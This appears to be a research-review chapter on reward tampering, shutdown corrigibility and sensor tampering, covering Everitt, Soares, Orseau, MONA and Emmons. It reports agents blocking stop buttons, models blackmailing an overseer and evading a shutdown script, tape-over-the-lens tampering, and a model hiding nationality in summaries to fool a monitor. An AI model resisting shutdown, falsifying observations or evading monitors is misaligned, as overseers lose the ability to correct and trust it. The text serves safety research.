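In the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, a user can correct the reward function. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward parameters start with the wrong signs, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also walk around the user, which cuts the link between the user and the reward function, or flip a parameter itself, which corrupts that link.

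The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The reward per step depends on what is in the goal area and on which function is in force:

| In the goal area | Starting function | Intended function | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Everything | 1 | −1 | 3 |

As before, a standard agent ends up with both parameters at +1 and everything in the goal area. It can either avoid the user and flip the diamond parameter, or let the user correct the function and then flip the rock parameter back.

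### Scoring the future with the present function

Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues develop from Schmidhuber's proposal, changes the sum that the agent maximises. At step k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last step. The new agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

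The present setting Θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent cannot influence it. In the grid, the agent now gives a score of 1 to a future with everything in the goal area and 2 to a future with only the rocks there, so it no longer gains by setting both parameters to +1.

The agent still adopts whatever function is in force at each step. If the user corrects the function halfway through, an agent that has been pushing rocks into the goal area will start clearing them out to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call such reversals time-inconsistency, or TI. The designer has to decide whether the agent should foresee them when it plans.

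A TI-considering agent foresees changes to its reward function. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what it would do in each situation under each possible reward function, and uses those predictions to choose its current action. If it passes the user, it will later gather the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. If it flips the diamond parameter, it will later gather everything, for a score of 1. If it does neither, it will gather the rocks, for a score of 2. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers rocks.

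A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions. It predicts that it will gather the rocks and score 2 whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user's tile lies on the direct route, so the agent steps on it and the user corrects the function. At the next step, the agent plans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond.

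| Agent | Passes the user? | Edits the function? | Gathers | Value by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Either way | Yes | Everything | −1 |
| TI-considering | No | No | Rocks | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Yes | No | Diamond | 1 |

Judged by what the designer wants, the agent that protects its faulty function does even worse than the one that rewrites it. Protecting the function would help if it were correct and the danger were an accidental change. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice between the variants to the designer, who has to weigh protection from accidental changes against the ability to correct the function.

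The causal influence diagrams differ by one arrow. The TI-considering agent's plan contains the path

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → reward by Θ₁,

so the agent has an incentive to control Θ₂, the reward function at the next step. The TI-ignoring agent's plan leaves out the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, and no path through Θ₂ remains.

The TI-ignoring agent's success also depends on where the user stands. If the user stood a few steps off the route, the agent would have no reason to make the detour and would gather rocks, as the TI-considering agent does. A direct learner would make the detour for the information.

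Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in an agent that learns what the user wants but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent the replacement.

All these agents score predicted futures with an explicit reward function. A language model usually has no such function when it acts, because training has already used the rewards to shape its policy. A designer therefore cannot add this remedy to a finished model by freezing a parameter.

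### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

- **It is private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the function and treat the agent accordingly. The agent may then edit it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **It is state-based**, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the later reward function. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for every step in which the diamond parameter is +1, hoping to send the agent to the user. The agent can earn the bonus by flipping the parameter itself.
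- **It is uninformative**, meaning that later versions of the function tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop. This fails if an agent can edit the function and learn something useful from how the user repairs it.

A TI-considering agent needs all three assumptions, and even then it may have an incentive to preserve its function. A TI-ignoring agent needs only the first two, because it plans as if it would never see the later functions. Everitt and colleagues expect many real systems will not fully satisfy these assumptions and recommend judging each case separately.

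### Paying an agent to accept a stop command

A stop command changes the agent's later actions more drastically than a new reward function does. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that if an agent treats its goal as settled, it can expect to achieve less of almost any goal while humans have the power to override it. Clark adds that the agent can reduce this loss without harming anyone, by making people less likely to use that power. The argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't be used to predict what a given system will do.

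*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the behaviour designers would prefer. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also helps keep correction possible by repairing safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reporting that they are broken, and by preserving the programmers' control over any further systems it builds.

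Soares and colleagues use a small model to study why an agent might block a stop command. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets a task score if the button isn't pressed and a shutdown score if it is. Suppose the task scores 10 points, a proper shutdown scores 2, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent's expected score is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. If it can block the button and lose only 1 point for doing so, it gets 10 - 1 = 9, so it blocks the button. If a shutdown scores 15 instead, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

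The obvious repair is to make both outcomes worth the same. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator. Unless the AI is indifferent to the explosion, it has reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the overseer. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a compensation when the button is pressed. For each first action a, this is

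f(a) = E(task score | not pressed, a) − E(shutdown score | pressed, a).

If the task is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 2, the compensation is 8, so the agent expects a score of 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. It won't give up any of that score to change the probability of a press. After a press, it still shuts down properly, because its last action affects the shutdown score but not the compensation.

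### Why indifference does not keep the link working

The compensation also cancels the agent's reasons to prepare for a shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery. Suppose that including a routine that stops the machines safely lowers the task score by 0.1, and that leaving it out makes a shutdown disastrous:

| | With the stop routine | Without it |
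|---|---|---|
| Task score if nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 | 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the routine out. The compensation exactly offsets the loss from a shutdown, however large, so the agent chooses its first action as though nobody would ever press the button. It has no incentive to block the command, but it won't give up even 0.1 to make sure the command has any effect.

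Such an agent can also misuse the button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", since the agent acts as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck.

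Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a repair called causal indifference. The agent maximises

E(task score | do(no command)) + E(shutdown score | do(command)),

where "do" means that someone outside the model sets the command, whatever the agent has done. The agent has to prepare for both cases but gains nothing by making either more likely. In the machinery example, the stop routine gives 9.9 + 0 = 9.9, and leaving it out gives 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent includes it. This is a path-specific objective that leaves out the agent's influence on the command.

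Under causal indifference, the agent has a reason to keep the machines stoppable, but no reason to tell the overseer when to stop them. The stop command has a fixed weight in the sum, so the agent gains nothing by helping the overseer decide well.

### What it takes for a person to be in control

Carey and Everitt set out conditions that cover the overseer's decision as well as the agent's response. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might talk a user out of ending the conversation or open a new window after the user has ended it. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

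- **Obedience:** If the person asks it to stop, it stops with probability 1, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** The agent ensures that the person asks it to stop whenever, given what the person knows, going on would be worse in expectation than stopping.
- **Caution:** Stopping the agent never leaves the person worse off, in expectation, than a neutral level of 0.

Together these guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is worth at least 0.

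Obedience depends on the channel, and vigilance can fail because of the sensor or the overseer. Caution addresses a problem that lies in none of these three. An agent that runs a power grid nobody else can operate might obey every command and inform everyone honestly, yet the overseer could not stop it without risking a blackout.

An agent can also stop at the right times without leaving the person in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction and then does the opposite of what the instruction says, so it still stops whenever stopping would be better for the user. If the user's wishes changed and they only wanted the chatbot to obey, it would fail them.

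These conditions are hard to build into an agent because vigilance and caution refer to what is actually good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could calculate that would have little need for stop commands. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate the merits of a plan, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

Another approach is direct learning, in which the agent treats a stop command as evidence that continuing would be bad. An agent that trusts this evidence stops because its goal is to do what the person wants. Carey and Everitt note that the agent may ignore the command if it thinks the person makes mistakes, or if it started with false beliefs about what the person wants. The direct learner that treated a new request as a mistake would probably dismiss a stop command too.

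### Interruptions during training

An agent that learns by trial and error, rather than planning with a stated objective, can also come to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

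They also give a two-state example. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or keep moving and earn 1 per step, but an operator may force it into an action that earns 0 while it moves. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Staying is worth 1.8 in total, while moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts but at most 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays where nobody can interrupt it.

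Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The learning rule then determines whether interruptions affect what the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the operator forced a different one. Sarsa uses the action that followed, so any reward lost to interruptions affects its estimates. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

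In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any situation where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. They call the corrected form of Sarsa "virtual" and the ordinary form "empirical". They also tested evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. In one grid world, a supervisor may halt the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random.

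| Method | Next action it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one that looks best | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, only total reward | Yes | No |

The methods that leave the off switch alone do so because they ignore anything that changes their later actions, which is also why they fail to avoid damaging themselves. A designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds only by treating the whisky as part of the environment and the off switch as a change to the agent's actions. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies.

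Langlois and Everitt show that the important difference between methods is the objective each one approaches in the long run. Earlier researchers had suspected that it was whether a method learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. But virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

In a third test, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it act for real. The agent earned a reward of 2 for doing the real task properly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in it, but if it exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor stopped the real run, with a penalty of 3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced policies that exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor stopped them. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, where exploiting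 the flaw earned 1 and nobody intervened. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each method gave the same result in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, although they earned the least, because their policies made the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

Safe interruptibility has the same gap as indifference. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to maintain the button or to leave its work in good order before a stop. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, which the agent should prepare for, may require a completely different solution. They also leave open whether every method that adjusts a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. The policy-gradient methods that developers use to train language models work this way.

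### Removing the preference for a longer run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes another way to remove the incentive, by training agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Such agents prefer one outcome to another only if both last equally long. Clark's argument does not apply to them, because it assumes the agent can rank any two outcomes.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. They rewarded each agent for making every possible run length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as possible in a run of any given length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

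Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent forgo reward. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. The neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues recognise this loss. It matters less when the designer gains little from a longer run, but many useful tasks require an agent to keep running until it finishes.

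### Tests on language models

Thorstad also reviews the evidence on shutdown resistance in language models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It used the affair to pressure the supervisor to cancel the shutdown. This was an attempt to tamper with the overseer, because the model tried to prevent the decision rather than the delivery of the command.

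Schlatter and colleagues tested the channel in an experiment published in 2026. They gave thirteen models mathematics problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

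The models were told to finish the problems but, at first, were not told to accept the shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply with it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt said to comply even if this interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt said the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

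Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that the models may have been unsure what they were supposed to do. When they told three leading models that they could comply by requesting the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model.

Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. No serious harm depended on the task, the evidence came from a single study of a single task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. These are good reasons not to generalise from the percentages, and newer models have since replaced the ones Schlatter and colleagues tested.

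The first result still matters for designing a stop command because it shows that a model with a task to finish may not let an announced shutdown take effect unless its instructions say which has priority. The reply suggests an easy fix, which is to tell the model in advance how to comply and that stopping comes first. This changes the model's instructions but not what its training rewarded, so the model may still have an incentive to resist. One could test for that incentive by keeping the instructions clear and raising the reward for finishing the task. Resistance should stay near zero if confusion was the whole cause, and rise if the model is weighing the command against its score.

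## When the agent falsifies the observations

An agent that scores every imagined future with its current reward function has no reason to rewrite that function or to block a correction. But the function still scores what the camera will show. In the diamond example, taping the lens adds 4 to the count no matter which reward function is in force.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. The reward function works as written and the reward arrives unaltered, but the reward is based on a false position.

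### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study an agent that can alter its own inputs however it likes. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a function d that changes what it observes next. The environment sends an observation oₑ, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). If the observation includes the reward, the agent can choose a d that always shows the maximum reward.

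Whether to use this "delusion box" depends on how sure the agent is that the box exists. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out the argument. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the agent gives to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it pays 1 if it exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most

r · P + 1 · (1 − P),

where r is the average reward for honest work in a world that has the box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is above 1 / (2 − r). If honest work earns 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. An agent that explores can bring P as close to 1 as it likes, so any agent whose honest work earns less than the maximum ends up in the box.

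Ring and Orseau argue the same for agents that pursue a fixed goal and for agents that earn reward by predicting their next observation. They find an exception in agents that seek knowledge, which score highest when they observe something they had thought unlikely. An illusion that such an agent creates does not surprise it. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and that few designers want an agent whose only goal is knowledge.

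### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues built a version of their grid world to isolate this failure. The agent now sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest observation of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

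The agent earns the most by stepping on the first special tile four times and then walking to the goal area, where every tile it sees appears to hold a diamond. With σ for the parameter of the sensor, the diagram contains the path

A₁ → σ₂ → O₂ → R₂,

which does not pass through the real diamonds at all.

### One camera or two

In this grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera, so a false picture can also mislead the agent. The diagram shows this as a second path, from the observation to the agent's next action and then to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing a sensor somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper with it.

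Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent and the reward function share a camera. Taping four pictures of diamonds over the lens earns 4 once the agent reaches the goal area, but with the lens covered it finds the area only a quarter of the time, so taping earns 1 on average. Keeping the lens clear and pushing two real diamonds into the area earns 2, so the agent does better by not tampering. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tape that one, steer by the other and earn 4.

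Having the agent and its overseer share a sensor is weak protection, because the agent can look around first, memorise the route and tape over the lens when it has nothing more to learn. Many real designs also don't share a sensor. For example, a coding agent reads its files directly while its overseer reads a report, so the agent can falsify the report without losing any information it needs.

### Scoring the whole history

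A reward function that receives only the latest observation has no information about how that observation was produced. A history-based reward function takes every observation and action so far as input, so it can detect that the agent visited the tile with the fake diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function can remove the problem whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, one step right and then stops, and any detour to the special tiles would end the reward.

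The proof is correct but of little practical use, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who already knows the right action in every situation could program the agent to take it. Designers want a function that detects when a task is finished and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to finish it. Outside a grid, an agent can cover a lens in many ways, so the function also has to detect new forms of tampering.

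A history-based reward function also cannot prevent the agent from installing a different one, after which the old function no longer determines the agent's reward. The designer therefore has to combine it with a remedy for channel tampering, such as current-reward-function optimisation.

### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's estimate of the world. He compares this with caring about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

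The calculation has two stages. The agent first looks for the model q₀ that best explains its history h of actions and observations, which is the model with the largest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is the model's probability before any evidence and is higher for simpler models. The model contains hidden states, such as the number of diamonds in a box. Let z be one possible course of these hidden states. The utility of the history is then

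u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z),

which is the average utility of the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely the model makes them.

In the diamond example, the agent that tapes the lens will see a count of 6. Its history also includes the taping, so an agent with a good model infers that it has delivered 2 diamonds and that the camera error is 4. It therefore scores 2, when it would have scored 4 by working. The remedy works only if the history includes actions, because an agent that considered only the pictures might well conclude that it had 6 diamonds.

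The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function cannot refer to particular parts of that model. Hibbard suggests supplying specifications, such as descriptions and images of the objects that matter, and matching them to structures in the model once it exists. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method requires the designer to know something about the environment.

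An inaccurate model causes trouble too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the proposal, gives the example of someone who models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer. It argues that agents with poor models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is true, but a model can be good for most purposes and still have no variable for the camera's condition. With such a model, the simplest explanation of a count of 6 is that there are 6 diamonds, so the agent again has an incentive to tape the camera.

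### What belief-based reward needs

Hibbard showed that the idea works in two examples. Everitt and colleagues worked out what it requires in general.

The reward function must be able to interpret the model's beliefs. Suppose one model stores 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour if used with the second. Even with a single model, the agent can game a reward function that misinterprets some of the model's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether training can make beliefs transparent.

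Observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time. A model that learns by predicting observations tracks the real diamonds only if they can affect something it will observe. They can in the grid, because the agent's view is clear at the start and a fifth fake clears it again. If the tape could never come off, the model could predict every later picture without representing the real diamonds. The designer can encourage the agent to keep its evidence clear by rewarding it only when it is certain that the task is complete.

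Finally, the agent must have no reason to alter its predictive model, since this would be another way to change its beliefs. As with reward functions, the remedy is for the agent at each step to judge all future beliefs by its present model. That model predicts that editing the agent's beliefs adds no diamonds, so the agent expects no reward from the edit. Again, a TI-considering agent may try to prevent its developers from retraining the model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to change or preserve it. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

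### A small test of reports against states

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) compares a score based on reports with one based on the state of the world. In its simulation, people ask for water and the agent must serve them within two steps, but it earns more by doing a task of its own. A learned measure rates how acceptable each action is for the people affected. If any actions rate at least 0.5, the agent may take only those.

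After training, Balogh added an action called "hide", which earned as much reward as the highest-reward version of the agent's own task and made the report show that everything was fine. When the measure had learned from reports, it gave "hide" the top rating, 1.00. The agent chose "hide" on almost every step, and somebody was waiting for water about half the time. The reported rate of harm was 0.000 per step, but the real rate was 0.264, about 22 times the unavoidable minimum.

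When the measure used changes in people's actual state, it rated hiding 0.20 whenever hiding would make someone miss out on water. Harm stayed at the minimum of 0.012. This held even in a variant where hiding removed the waiting person from the agent's view. The measure counted a request as a failure if it vanished before anyone had served it, so the agent could not gain by making the evidence disappear.

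The comparison favours the state-based measure, because in the main variant the agent could falsify the report but not the observation of people's state. Balogh also computed that measure from a supplied model of the ordinary actions, and acknowledges that an agent that could fake the delivery of water would defeat it. The experiment is best read as support for rewarding only success that has left evidence. A designer can apply that rule without reading an agent's beliefs.

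### Removing the reason to prepare

Tampering with a sensor often takes preparation. For example, the agent may spend time covering a camera to collect extra reward later. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the successor to decoupled approval, removes the incentive to prepare because it trains each action only on its immediate score. It doesn't require the agent to have explicit beliefs or the overseer to recognise tampering.

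Training favours the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward in state s and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, which looks ahead to the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only one whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove the corresponding result about incentives. An ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the next state and over the reward and approval for its current action.

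### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on sensor tampering in Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid world with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designer expects the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

The agent receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. An honest delivery therefore earns a little less than 1. Delivering both boxes earns at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, even if it takes the whole episode. An agent that maximises its total reward should block the camera whenever it has time to deliver both boxes. The agent gains because the blocked camera fails to record that the task is over; the camera does not count the boxes.

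Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that delivers one box as quickly as possible, then based their approval of each action on how well that policy would do from the resulting state. Suppose the agent can deliver a box in four steps. A step towards delivery has a reward of −0.01 and leads to a state with a value of 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so it scores 0.96. A step aside to prepare to block the camera has the same reward but leaves delivery five steps away, so it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. The myopic agent takes the direct route because neither score includes the reward for the second box, which would come many steps later.

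With accurate approval, the MONA agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps, it blocked the camera more often. They also added random errors to the approval, which made the fully myopic agent less reliable at the task, as expected when good and bad steps may differ by only 0.02. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance, and even with large errors the agent did well without tampering at some horizon.

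The safe horizon depends on how hard the tampering is. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. A designer usually won't know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes, so the result does not give a safe horizon for a real system.

MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering that it could block the camera. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a neural-network policy that always blocked it. MONA trained the blocking away in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to block the camera as well as guiding exploration.

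### Approval must not depend on results

Checking how actions turn out to improve the approval can restore the incentive to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues show why, using a language model that reviewed loan applications in two steps. The model first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor checked the summary. The model then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model scored 1 when its decision matched the rewarded one and −1 when it didn't, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

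Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor found nothing, and the model scored above 0.4. Under MONA, the model stayed at about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

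Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on whether a frozen copy of the model, given the summary, made the rewarded decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because this steered the frozen copy. The agent was still myopic, but the approval now rewarded it for writing summaries that led to successful deception.

Relying on the overseer's predictions instead prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They recommend more monitoring for 2025 systems and propose MONA mainly for later ones, whose plans people may be unable to check.

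### The 2026 reproduction

Heath confirmed the contrast in Camera Dropbox using result files the MONA team had released, not a new full training run. In those results, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent with ideal approval never tampered.

Ideal approval comes from a policy that already solves the task, and a designer would not normally have one. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples of behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an intended solution, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to tampering. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

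No agent trained this way returned to frequent tampering, but even the best one seldom did the task properly. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 that an agent gets by wandering for 50 steps. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to tamper, so the lack of frequent tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Most configurations also had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent honest agent, or one that has found a weakness in the classifiers.

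### Sensor tampering that a myopic agent would still do

A myopic agent still has an incentive to tamper when tampering raises its reward in the same step. Suppose the diamond example has only one step, and the camera counts the diamonds at the end. Working earns 2 and taping the lens earns 4, so a myopically trained agent learns to tape the lens unless the approval lowers the score for taping by more than 2. Falsely reporting that a bug is fixed is a common example, since the agent can complete the whole deception in one action.

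MONA's protection therefore depends on what counts as one step. If a step is a single command, covering a camera and collecting the reward are probably separate steps. But if a step is an afternoon's work followed by one rating, the agent can do both before the rating arrives, and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

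A myopic agent may also exploit a sensor that is already broken. If a box is already blocking the camera, pushing another box into the hole earns a reward of 1 immediately. REALab agents behaved similarly when they moved a register that lay on their route. MONA also doesn't prevent accidental tampering.

### When an assistant hides things to help

In all these cases, the agent gains reward that the designer did not intend. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what a person wants would ever interfere with that person's observations. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. In the partially observable version, each may see only part of the world.

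An action interferes with the person's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding randomness, without knowing the true state.

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing beyond what the person observes, the two can always do as well as possible without the assistant interfering with the person's observations. In their example, an assistant installs a software package on a machine whose logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the package works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5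 on average, so it is better to skip it and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, which raises the average to 0.5. An assistant with the right objective therefore reveals any error message, whereas training on human approval can reward hiding it.

The result changes when the assistant knows more than the person. Suppose the person asks for a list of ten versions of a package. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software, and it cannot send the person a message. It does best to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal solution requires an action like this.

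A person who knows the assistant's rule for deleting entries learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though deletion seems to remove information. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, taking into account what the person can infer from knowing it. They prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference in this sense. The proof offers little reassurance to a person who doesn't know that the assistant is filtering the list.

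An assistant may also falsify an observation to find out what the person wants. For example, a person may be choosing between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors but from different makers. The assistant makes one look as if it has graphics processors, because the person's choice will then reveal which type to pick for later jobs. The person loses a little on this job and may gain on many others. Unlike deleting entries from a list, this puts something false in the record. Emmons and colleagues show that the incentive remains even if the assistant can send messages to the person, as long as the person picks whichever option looks best at the moment.

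Last, interference can help a person who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better, and its advantage is equally likely to be 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact advantage. A short summary says only which option is better, so the person expects an advantage of 4. In the model of error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose the better option more reliably when its advantage is larger. With their rationality parameter set to 1, the choices work out as follows:

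| The assistant shows | Expected advantage | Chance of choosing the better option | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| The manual | 1 or 7 | 73.1% or 99.9% | 3.86 |

The person does slightly better with less information, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere with the observations. This incentive can exist even when neither side knows anything the other doesn't, so better communication won't necessarily remove it. It also depends heavily on the model of human error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

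In a simulation of the trade-off, a person chose among five products, each with one quality that the person could see and one that only the assistant might know. The assistant could hide products from the person. When it knew nothing extra, hiding any product lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the person knew about it. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the person.

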